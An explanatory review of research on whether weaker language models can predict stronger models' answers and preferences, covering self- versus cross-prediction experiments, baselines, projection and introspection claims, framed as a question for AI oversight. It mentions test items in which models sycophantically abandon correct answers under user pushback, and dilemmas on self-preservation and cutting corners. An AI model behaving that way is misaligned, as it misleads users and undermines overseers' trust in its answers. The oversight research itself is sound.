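# Experiments in which weaker AI models predict stronger models' choices and preferences

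## What it means for a weaker model to predict a stronger one

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer written prompts. In a growing number of experiments, researchers ask one model to predict what another will answer, choose or prefer, and then run the second model to check the prediction. The question is whether a less capable model can predict a more capable model's choices and preferences, but few of the experiments were designed to answer it. Many test whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does, so readers have to pick the weaker-to-stronger comparisons out of the results.

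The predictor is the model that makes the forecast, and the target is the model whose answer, choice or behaviour it forecasts. In self-prediction, a model forecasts its own behaviour; in cross-prediction, it forecasts a different model's. The capability gap is the difference in ability between predictor and target on some stated measure. Self-prediction is a useful comparison when studying weak predictors because a model may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use and an outside observer of its behaviour cannot. If a target forecasts itself correctly half the time and a weaker model forecasts it correctly only a third of the time, the target's behaviour can be predicted better than the weaker model predicts it. If both are correct a third of the time, the difficulty may lie in the task rather than in the capability gap.

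Prediction matters to people who oversee AI systems because they can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet in use. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that tests are scarcest for long tasks with tools and several parties, which are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. Overseers have to rely on forecasts for those tasks, and would presumably like them to come from a model they already trust, which will often be an older or smaller one. Humans may also become the weaker party. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) expect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that future systems will behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably.

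### Weaker by which measure

There is no single measure of a model's capability. Burns and colleagues ranked models of one family by the amount of computation used in their initial training, a measure of size. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) described GPT-4o as more capable than Llama 70B based on their general standing in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built on people's votes between pairs of answers. A researcher can also compare two models only on the task being studied.

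These measures do not always agree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models forecast other models' answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Qwen3-32B was the largest of the three open-weight predictors by parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside the model), but it was the least accurate of all five at 65.0%, slightly below the smaller gpt-oss-20b at 66.9% and gemma-3-27B-it at 68.2%.

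Predicting a model's answers is also a different skill from answering the same questions well. A poor diagnostician, for example, might know very well what a good one tends to say. So the claim that a weaker model predicted a stronger one means little unless we know by which measure the first model was weaker.

### What there is to predict

The hardest thing to predict is a model's exact output. Nobody expects a word-for-word match on a long answer, so experimenters usually ask about a property of the output, such as which of four options the target will pick, whether the number it gives will be even, or what the second character of its reply will be. Binder and colleagues also did this because a model asked to give its own exact answer to a hypothetical prompt can ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer the prompt.

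Predicting whether the target will answer correctly is a different task. A predictor can expect a strong model to solve an equation that the predictor cannot solve itself, much as a club chess player can expect a grandmaster to win without foreseeing the moves. But the predictor needs some sense of how hard the question is, because correctness depends on the facts as well as on the target.

In other experiments, the predictor estimates how often a behaviour occurs over many cases. In the sycophancy test that Blandfort and Pawar used, each condition is one subject from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. The predictor estimates how often the target abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user pushes back, rather than predicting what it does on single questions.

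A preference between options is the closest of these to what people mean by "wants". Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. They required 20 models to perform tasks as well as rank them, so that the study did not rely only on what the models said they preferred. If a model's choices are consistent enough, a researcher can summarise them by giving each option a number, called a utility, which is higher for options the model chooses more often. A predictor can then try to forecast those numbers.

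Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. Suppose a target abandons 30 of 100 correct answers under pressure. A predictor that estimates a 30% rate is exactly right about the rate but may be unable to identify which 30 answers the target will abandon. If it picked 30 at random, it would be right about 58 of the 100 on average, while predicting that the target never abandons an answer would be right about 70. Similarly, a predictor might correctly predict every recorded choice between two tasks but fail when the wording or the stakes change, whereas a claim about the target's preferences should still hold after such changes.

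### What the predictor has to go on

The simplest method is to give the predictor only the question or a description of the situation. Any information it has about the target must then come from its training. This is a handicap for a weak predictor, which will often be the older model, because its training text may contain nothing about a target that did not yet exist.

Researchers can instead put evidence about the target into the prompt, either records of what it did elsewhere or its explanation of an earlier answer. Mayne and colleagues showed the predictor a question, the target's answer, and a counterfactual question, which changed a few features of the original (at most two in most of their datasets). For example, the new question might describe the same patient with higher cholesterol. The predictor had to say how the target would answer the new question. It predicted once without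 the target's explanation of its first answer and once with it, so the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped.

Predictors other than language models can also use records of a target's decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a statistical model inferred a target's unseen actions from its other recorded decisions. In harder versions, it had to apply what it had learned to a new framing of the decision or a new subject area. More capable targets were more coherent across settings, so predicting them accurately required less information about the particular setting. A wide capability gap therefore need not make the target harder to predict, and may make it easier if the predictor can find the pattern in the target's decisions.

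The most resource-intensive method is finetuning, which means training an existing model further on examples that pair a prompt with the answer the model should give. This training adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. In these experiments, each prompt is a question about the target, and each answer is what the target actually did.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard comparison between a self-trained model and a cross-trained one. Both learn from identical data about the target, so if the self-trained model predicted better, that would suggest privileged access. Binder and colleagues introduced the design with pairs such as GPT-4o and Llama 70B, each trained to predict the other.

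How much a predictor's failure shows depends on the method. A predictor that fails without having seen any examples of the target's behaviour may lack information about the target. That explanation is less likely if it still fails after seeing thousands of examples.

### The most-common-answer baseline

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual one is the most-common-answer baseline, the score from always guessing the target's most frequent answer to that type of question. If a target picks option A in 80 of 100 cases, always guessing A scores 80% without considering the details of any case. A predictor with 70% accuracy has learned nothing useful, since it scores ten points below the baseline. A predictor with 84% accuracy has gained four of the 20 points between the baseline and a perfect score, or a fifth of the possible improvement.

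Mayne and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to explanations, dividing the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. Binder and colleagues simply count any self-prediction that does not beat the baseline as a failure.

The accuracy a predictor can get by always guessing the most common answer depends on the type of question. If the target says "no" 95 times in 100, 90% accuracy is poor, because always guessing "no" would score 95%. If the target spreads its answers evenly over four options, the same strategy would score only 25%, so 45% is respectable. For rates of behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar use the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, and a predictor that gives the same rate every time scores zero.

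The baseline is slightly unfair to a predictor that hasn't seen the target's answers, because the baseline is computed from those answers. If such a predictor only matches the baseline, it may have correctly predicted the target's general tendency, but it hasn't shown that it can predict how the target's answers vary from case to case.

### Projection

A predictor can also beat the baseline by projection, without knowing anything about the target. It answers the question itself and predicts that the target will give the same answer, or it uses its own confidence to forecast whether the target will be right. People do something similar when they overestimate how many others share their opinions.

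Projection often works, because language models resemble one another even in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

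Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more in their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. The resemblance is strongest when both models are accurate, and it is also stronger between models of similar size, so it is less help to a small model predicting a much larger one.

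Projection also has a hard limit. Suppose the target answers 90% of questions correctly and the predictor 70%. The target is then right and the predictor wrong on at least 20% of the questions. Projection predicts the target's answer wrongly on all of these, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Kim and colleagues found the same effect in models that judge other models. A judge that marked by its own answers underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

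A result from Mayne and colleagues suggests that predictors project their own answers onto the target when they have no better information, though in this case the target was weaker than the predictors. Three predictors saw only the new question, with no information about the target's behaviour. Their accuracy was low for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that behaved least like them because it chose the same class almost every time. Always guessing its most common answer would have been very accurate. A better test of a predictor therefore uses cases where its own answer differs from the target's, because projection cannot produce a correct prediction there.

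### The contrast with weak-to-strong generalization

The phrase "weak-to-strong" already belongs to a different experiment, which Burns and colleagues introduced at OpenAI. They finetuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then finetuned a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the large model learned from correct answers and supplied a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

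gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

Later work has produced much stronger results. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) filtered out the weak labels that looked unreliable and obtained students that matched, and sometimes surpassed, models trained on correct answers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models, and a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. However, the agents' best method produced no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

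These results are not evidence that a weak model can predict a strong one. The weak model labels sentences or chess puzzles for the strong model to learn from, and makes no predictions about the strong model. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as teacher and Llama 3 8B as student, notes that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 0. To score high, the student must depart from the teacher's answers where they are wrong, so a teacher that used its own answers to predict the student's would be wrong on exactly those questions.

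## GPT-4o and Llama 70B trained to predict each other

Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model has privileged access to its own behaviour by comparing models trained to predict themselves with models trained to predict another model. The test is most convincing when the model predicting the other is the more capable of the two, so their definition of introspection requires this. They also ran the reverse comparison, in which the weaker Llama 70B predicted GPT-4o, and this is the part relevant to whether a weaker model can predict a stronger one. It served as a control, because if self-prediction wins in both directions, the reason can't be that one model is better at everything.

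They released a preprint in October 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### From an ordinary prompt to a question about the target

Each item starts as an ordinary prompt. In one example, the target model is given "Laos, Peru, Fiji", is asked for the next country, and answers "Togo". The experimenters then put the same prompt inside a hypothetical question: if you were asked this, what would be the second character of your response? That question and the correct reply, "o", form one training example, which doesn't include the word "Togo".

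The questions ask about six kinds of property:

- the first, second or third character of the answer
- the first, second or third word
- whether the answer starts with a vowel
- whether a number is even or odd
- whether the chosen option belongs to a stated set ("either A or C")
- whether the choice fits a described attitude, such as seeking wealth

Binder and colleagues call the last of these "ethical stance", and it comes closest to a preference.

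The training examples came from six datasets: sentences from Wikipedia, sequences of countries and colours, school science questions, and two sets of short dilemmas about wealth and power. Another six were used only for testing: sentences from stories, sequences of animals and of English words, the MMLU exam, and dilemmas about short-term gain and self-preservation. Memorised answers therefore don't help in the tests. For example, a predictor that had learned whether its target would raise prices had to predict whether the target would cut corners on quality to improve this quarter's profits.

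Each predictor trained on about 30,000 examples and then had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. With reasoning allowed, a model could write down "Togo" and read off the second letter, but Binder and colleagues wanted both steps to happen inside the network. This restriction suits a study of introspection, but it makes the test harder than an overseer would need, since an overseer could let a weak predictor reason before it answers.

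The experimenters first finetuned each target model on its own answers. This slightly changed its behavior, so they trained the outside predictor on the changed model's answers. "GPT-4o" as a target therefore means a GPT-4o that has already learned to predict itself. They finetuned Llama with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and the OpenAI models through OpenAI's own service, whose method the company does not disclose.

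### How well the targets predicted themselves

On the held-out datasets, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. The starting figures probably understate how well the models could predict themselves, because models without finetuning refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

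The averages also combine very easy and very hard questions. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether its choice would be among the stated options 92.3% of the time, the second character of its response 49.8% of the time, and the third word 8.8% of the time. Its 49.4% average therefore doesn't mean that it can predict half of its behavior.

Some of the shortfall arises because the model being predicted can be inconsistent. In the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarises the paper, the researchers explain that OpenAI's models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. They sampled repeatedly to allow for this, but it still limits how accurate any prediction can be.

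### The two directions compared

Each model was better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, 12.8 points higher than the 36.6% achieved by Llama, the weaker model by its standing in Chatbot Arena. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, 16.7 points higher than GPT-4o's 31.8%.

Llama's 36.6% and GPT-4o's 31.8% don't show that the weaker model was the better predictor, because each model was predicting the other's answers, and one set of answers may be easier to guess. Suppose that always guessing the most common answer scored 35% when the target was GPT-4o and 25% when it was Llama. Llama, predicting GPT-4o, would then have beaten that baseline by only 1.6 percentage points, while GPT-4o, predicting Llama, would have beaten its baseline by 6.8. If the baselines were swapped, Llama would have beaten its baseline by 11.6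 points and GPT-4o would have scored 3.2 points below its own.

The paper marks the actual baselines as stars on a chart without giving their values, so the models' leads over them can only be estimated roughly from the text. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy, slightly above its baseline, and Llama predicted itself with 26.4% accuracy, which was not above its own. The baseline was therefore a little under 32.6% for the original GPT-4o and at least 26.4% for the original Llama. If training didn't change the baselines, Llama beat the baseline for GPT-4o by four or five points, and GPT-4o beat the baseline for Llama by at most five. Either lead is less than a tenth of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The true leads may be smaller, since finetuning can make a model's answers more uniform and so raise its baseline.

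Another reason not to rely on the difference between 36.6% and 31.8% is that GPT-4o scored 35.1% at predicting Llama in a separate run with 30,000 examples. With that figure, the two directions are only 1.5 points apart. Binder and colleagues do not explain why it differs from the 31.8% in their main result.

### Every pair with a weaker predictor

A fairer comparison changes the predictor but keeps the target, and therefore the baseline, the same. Binder and colleagues provide a grid of how well each model predicts every other model's behaviour, averaged over all tasks, including those used in training. In five of the pairs, the predictor is weaker than the target. The paper cites a public ranking only for GPT-4o over Llama. OpenAI's three models are ranked here by generation, and GPT-3.5 is ranked below Llama because it was much worse at predicting itself, which is a narrow measure.

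The table below adds two comparisons from the same grid. The first shows how well the predictor forecast the target's behaviour after training only on its own answers, which taught it the task's format but nothing about the target. The second shows how well the forecasts it made after training on the target matched its own behaviour.

| Predictor → target | Accuracy after training on the target's answers | Accuracy after training only on its own answers | Target predicting itself | Forecasts that fit the predictor's own behaviour |
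|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 → GPT-4o | 42% | 36% | 50% | 53% |
| Llama 70B → GPT-4o | 37% | 27% | 50% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 → GPT-4o | 32% | 30% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 → GPT-4 | 28% | 28% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 → Llama 70B | 30% | 25% | 49% | 38% |

No weaker predictor came within seven points of the target's own score. But the scores of GPT-4o's predictors differed by as much as ten points, so the choice of weak model matters a good deal. GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company, did best. This fits the suggestion, which later work tested, that similarity between models explains much of the result.

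Llama scored ten points higher at predicting GPT-4o when trained on GPT-4o's answers than when trained on its own, so it did learn something about GPT-4o. In the same comparison, GPT-4 gained six points and GPT-3.5 gained two. But GPT-3.5 was no better at predicting GPT-4 after training on thousands of examples of GPT-4's behaviour than after training on its own.

The last column shows that in all five pairs, the forecasts fit the predictor better than they fit the target. Although Llama was trained on GPT-4o's answers, its forecasts matched GPT-4o 37% of the time and Llama itself 45% of the time. The same holds for the four other cross-trained models in the grid, which predicted targets no stronger than themselves. Projection would produce this pattern, because the predictor would learn how to answer questions of this form and then largely answer them about itself. The evidence isn't conclusive,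 because finetuning may also have made the predictors easier to predict in general, which would inflate the last column.

The wording of the questions seems to have made little difference to accuracy, at least for a predictor that was stronger than its target. The questions all asked what "you" would answer, even when the correct reply came from a different model, and a commenter on the forum post worried that this misled the predictors. Binder and colleagues later tested this for the conference version by training GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 with "another model" in place of "you". Accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, still below the 48.6% that GPT-4 scored when predicting itself.

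### Forecasts of how likely an answer is

A model doesn't always give the same answer to a prompt, so a good forecast should also reflect how likely each answer is. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is "a" in 70% of its answers, so a well-calibrated forecaster predicting that character should say "a" 70% of the time.

To measure this, Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers and 20 forecasts for each of 1,000 prompts, this time at temperature 1, which keeps the randomness. They sorted the possible replies into bins by how often the target gave them, measured the gap between the actual and forecast frequencies in each bin, and averaged the gaps to get a score, where 0 is perfect.

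For the second character in the animal task, Llama's forecasts of itself were off by 8.7 points on average after training, down from 23.0 before. GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama were off by 21.3. GPT-4o's forecasts of itself were off by 12.5 points after training, compared with 18.3 before. Llama's forecasts of GPT-4o were off by 20.9, slightly worse than GPT-4o's forecasts of itself before training. The training examples contained only the most likely reply to each prompt, so the self-trained models had no examples of the frequencies to learn from. Binder and colleagues take the self-trained models' good calibration as a further sign of privileged access.

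The paper also reports that the models were well calibrated even for their second and third most likely replies, with errors of 3 to 5 points. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model gives its third most likely reply at most a third of the time, and usually much less often, which leaves little room for a large error.

### Forecasts of preference-like choices

After training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own choices on the ethical-stance questions rose from 78.0% to 86.8%, Llama's from 60.4% to 72.7%, and GPT-3.5's from 38.7% to 62.1%. Because the answers are yes or no, always guessing a model's more common answer scores at least 50%, and a model that nearly always declines the greedy option is easy to predict.

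For cross-prediction of these choices the paper has a bar chart without values, and the only printed numbers that compare the two models are the calibration scores. They point in opposite directions for the weaker and the stronger predictor:

| Target | Error of its own forecasts | Error of the other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.9 | 42.4 (Llama, the weaker model) |
| Llama 70B | 25.3 | 19.5 (GPT-4o, the stronger model) |

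Llama's forecasts of GPT-4o's choices were off by 42.4 points on average. Always forecasting 50% could never produce an error above 50 points, so Llama's forecasts were close to useless as estimates of how often GPT-4o would make a given choice. GPT-4o forecast Llama's choices better than Llama itself did, and self-training did not improve Llama's forecasts of its own choices (its error was 24.8 points before training).

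This result is the clearest sign in the paper that a capability gap could matter more for predicting preferences than for predicting surface features of the text. But it comes from only one pair of models, and something other than capability may explain it. For instance, GPT-4o might have unusual leanings on these dilemmas, and Llama would then predict them badly if it assumed GPT-4o shared its own.

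The dilemmas are also weak measures of preference. The target reads a line or two and must reply with a single letter, and its choice has no consequences. A correct forecast shows that the predictor can predict the target's answers to such questions, but not that it can predict what the target would do with a real pricing decision.

### More data, and other explanations

Binder and colleagues checked whether the outside predictors did worse only because they had seen too few examples, using GPT-4o as the predictor. Its accuracy at predicting Llama was 30.8% after 1,000 examples, 34.7% after 5,000 and 35.2% after 10,000, and it rose no further up to 30,000. With GPT-4 as the target, accuracy levelled off at 36.2% after 20,000. Both plateaus are more than 13 percentage points below the target's accuracy at predicting itself. The check covers only a strong predictor, as they report no similar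 results for Llama predicting GPT-4o. A weak model might learn more slowly and still be improving at 30,000 examples, or it might level off sooner and at a lower accuracy.

In the forum discussion, the researchers mention unreported earlier runs in which self-prediction also stopped improving beyond a certain amount of data. To them, this suggests that finetuning brings out an ability the model already had rather than teaching it many new facts about itself. If so, the outsider's task differs from the target's, because the outsider has to learn facts about the target from the examples.

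Binder and colleagues think the target had not memorised facts about itself before the experiment, because its forecasts were poor before finetuning. But many of the untrained models' errors were refusals, which weakens this argument. A simple rule in the target's behaviour, such as repeating the last item in a sequence, probably doesn't explain its advantage. Another capable model should have learned such a rule from the examples, yet the other models still predicted the target less accurately than it predicted itself.

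Finally, self-training might make a model more predictable without giving it any self-knowledge. To test this, the researchers resampled the test prompts so that the answers were about as varied after training as before, and the results held.

### The changed-behaviour test

If a model's forecasts of its own behaviour come from its present workings rather than remembered facts, they should change when its behaviour does. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and finetuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. This changed how GPT-4o answered many other prompts. The new training included no hypothetical questions, so the model saw no examples of forecasts that matched its new behaviour.

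The experimenters then looked only at held-out prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, and compared its forecasts with its old and new behaviour. The forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Adjusting for the model having become more predictable changed the figures to 36.3% and 21.3%.

On ethical stance, 76.0% of forecasts matched the new answer and 24.0% matched the old one. Every forecast had to match one or the other, because the question was yes-or-no and its answer had changed, so 76.0% is well above the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 did even better, at 92.4%. Llama's results were mixed. Its forecasts matched its new ethical stance in 61.3% of cases, but on whether its choice would be among the stated options, they matched its old behaviour in 69.6% of cases.

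Binder and colleagues did not include a second model in this test, but they argue that one trained on the same data would be unlikely to foresee how the target's behaviour shifted on other prompts. The argument seems right to me as far as it goes, and it points to a problem for oversight. After an update, a weak predictor trained on a record of GPT-4o's answers would keep predicting the old GPT-4o until somebody collected new answers and retrained it, whereas GPT-4o's own forecasts partly adjusted by themselves.

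### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues propose that a model might predict itself through self-simulation, computing its usual response internally and then extracting the requested property, without writing anything down. If asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", the model's earlier layers would work out the word it would have said, perhaps "Fuji", and its later layers would pick out the "u".

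This explanation is speculation, since the researchers did not look inside any of the models, but several results fit it. Llama's accuracy at predicting its own answers fell from 63.7% for the first character to 47.7% for the second and 30.0% for the third, and from 67.3% for the first word to 12.2% for the second. A model that simulates its next word would have trouble with the words after it. Good calibration also fits, if the model simulates the whole spread of its likely answers.

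Commenters on the forum post thought even this description was too strong. In their view, finetuning teaches the model to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer a plain question such as "what is the third letter of the next country?" A model would naturally agree with itself on a reworded question. The researchers replied that the model must still compute a property of an answer it has not written, and that a second model can't do this for the first, even with the first model's data. They granted that the mechanism could be quite simple, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether to call it introspection.

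The dispute matters little for a weaker predictor. On both accounts, the target predicts itself well because it can run itself. Llama can run only itself, not GPT-4o, which would explain why so many of its predictions described Llama's own behavior.

### Models without finetuning

Without finetuning, Llama predicted GPT-3.5 better than GPT-3.5 predicted itself, and GPT-4 predicted itself only a little better than other models predicted it. The researchers reported this in the discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, in reply to commenters who found it obvious that a model would predict itself best.

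In the paper's grid of untrained models, Llama's forecasts matched GPT-4o's behaviour 24% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4's forecasts, 18% for GPT-3.5's and 31% for GPT-4o's own. These low scores are a poor measure of what the models knew, because so many refusals were counted as errors. They do show that an overseer who simply asks an older model in this format what a newer one would do should expect poor answers.

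### Where self-prediction gave no advantage

GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models predicted it on the held-out tasks, and no better on the training tasks. The researchers say on the forum that GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own answers fairly well but struggled to extract a property from them, so it seems to have failed at the second step of self-simulation. They add that if they had run the project a year earlier, they would have found nothing that looked like introspection. A weak model can thus fail as a predictor because the question format is too hard for it, regardless of what it knows about the target.

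Stronger models also struggled to predict their own longer outputs. Most models could not beat the most-common-answer baseline at predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether a film review would be favourable. Self-prediction training did not improve GPT-4o's predictions of whether its answers would be correct or whether a user's remarks would sway them. It scored between 47% and 55% on those tasks with or without the training. Binder and colleagues left the harder properties out of the main comparison, reasoning that a model that can't predict a property at all can't show an advantage in predicting it. As a result, there are no figures for how well Llama would predict GPT-4o's longer answers, which an overseer would care about most.

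## Later tests of whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Since Binder and colleagues published their results, other researchers have tested whether models predict themselves better than other models can on other tasks, and they disagree. Two groups trained the same pair of small models and reached opposite conclusions. The answer matters for weaker predictors because if a target model predicts itself using information no other model can get, a weaker model will be less accurate however many examples it sees. Otherwise, another model could in principle do as well, and the practical problem is choosing the right one.

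### Telling privileged access from good guessing

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. People know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from what they observe. A language model could produce a correct report about itself either way, so the report alone doesn't show that the model has privileged access.

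*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore say that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, hardly anything would qualify, because an outsider with enough computing power could examine every part of the model.

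Comparing the target's copy with a cross-trained predictor tests for this, because both learn from the same records of the target's behaviour. If the copy still predicts better, and does so whichever of the two models is the target, neither the records nor general ability can explain its lead. But the copy might lead because it already resembled the target before training. Swapping the roles doesn't rule that out, since each model resembles itself.

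### Sampling temperature

In an earlier study, Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words) was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a simple form of introspection.

Song and colleagues suspected that the model was only judging how wild the sentence sounded. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. Regardless of the actual temperature, all four nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

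A second experiment used only the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The model that had just written the sentence, the same model reading it afresh, and a different model each guessed whether the temperature had been high or low. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the other models.

This is limited evidence against privileged access. No judge beat random guessing, so the experiment could not have revealed a small advantage for the writer. There is also little reason to expect a model to know its temperature, because the software applies it after the network has computed the probability of each word. Temperature therefore affects the network's later computations only through the words already chosen, which an outsider can also read. The results also don't show the effect of a capability gap, because the paper groups all the outside judges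 of a model together.

### Grammar and the similarity account

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested introspection about language, where researchers can measure a model's internal state directly. A language model assigns every sentence a probability, so researchers can see which of two sentences it favours without asking it. They can also ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. If the model has privileged access to its internal state, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a very similar model's probabilities.

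They found no such advantage in 21 open models, in either grammar or word prediction. Their explanation is that models predict similar models best, and no model is more similar to a target than the target itself. A model can therefore predict itself better than any other model does, even without special access to its own workings.

A simple formula shows how this account differs from privileged access:

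accuracy = a + b × (similarity of predictor to target) + c × (1 if they are the same model, otherwise 0)

If similarity alone explains why a model predicts itself better, privileged access adds nothing and c is zero. Suppose a predictor with nothing in common with the target scores 20%, and each tenth of similarity adds three points. A predictor with a similarity of 0.5 would score 35%, and the target would score 50% on itself. A researcher who compared only those two would see a self-advantage of 15 points, even though the target had no privileged access. A predictor with a similarity of 0.95 would score 48.5%, reducing the advantage to 1.5 points. Privileged access would show up only if the target scored clearly higher than this nearly identical predictor.

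Binder and colleagues did not test a predictor nearly identical to GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's 12.8-point lead over Llama 70B in predicting its own behaviour could come from introspection or just from being more similar to itself. Their test on a model retrained to behave differently doesn't separate these explanations either, because the retrained model is also most similar to its retrained self.

The similarity account suggests choosing a weak predictor for its similarity to the target rather than for its capability. A small model from the target's own family, trained on much the same data, might predict the target better than a stronger model from another developer. If it were similar enough, it could come close to the target's score at predicting itself. If the target has privileged access to itself, the small model would score lower however similar it was. The small model would also need enough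 ability to answer the questions, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Models explaining their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues make the strongest case for a self-advantage. They trained "explainer" models to describe what happens inside a target network. The targets were mostly Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about eight billion parameters each.

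In the first task, the explainer had to describe one feature of the target's internal activity, a pattern of numbers that appears when the target reads certain kinds of text. If a pattern appears at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The experimenters fed the pattern into the explainer as though it were a word. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the description by how well it matched a reference description.

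Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, while Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger and more capable model, scored at most 74.1. Li and colleagues also trained two close relatives of the target, whose results bear on the similarity account. In the table, activation similarity compares the two models' internal activity on the same text. The last column is from a harder test, in which the explainer described the target's whole internal state at one word. A good description let another model predict where in a text that state would recur.

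| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Activation similarity to the target | Score on features | Score on whole states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | identical before training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (previous version) | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained further to follow instructions) | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

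The two relatives described the target's features as well as the target did. On whole states, the previous version again matched the target, and scores fell as similarity to the target fell. The results were similar with Gemma-2-9B as the target, except that its instruction-trained relative scored 57.1, well above Gemma-2-9B's 43.5 on itself. Li and colleagues attribute this to abilities the relative gained from instruction training. They take their results as evidence of privileged access, but on this task the target beat only the less similar models, as expected under the similarity account.

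The outsiders also had a handicap that has little to do with self-knowledge. Two networks can represent the same thing with different numbers, so Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B had to learn to translate the target's patterns before they could describe them. The target needed no translation, which accounted for part of its advantage. When the experimenters prepared the 70B model's translation in advance, its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 on features and from 12.6 to 33.8 on whole states.

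The other two tasks are closer to predicting behaviour, because the explainer has to say what the target will do after a change. In activation patching, experimenters run the target on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target will still answer "France". Qwen3-8B predicted its own result exactly in 64.0% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's in 54.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. Translation doesn't account for this lead, because Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself when the experimenters hid the inserted activity from it, compared with Llama's 54.1% when Llama could see it.

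In the last task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. Qwen predicted its own answers with 83.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 58.1%. Llama predicted its own answers with 63.8% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 56.7%.

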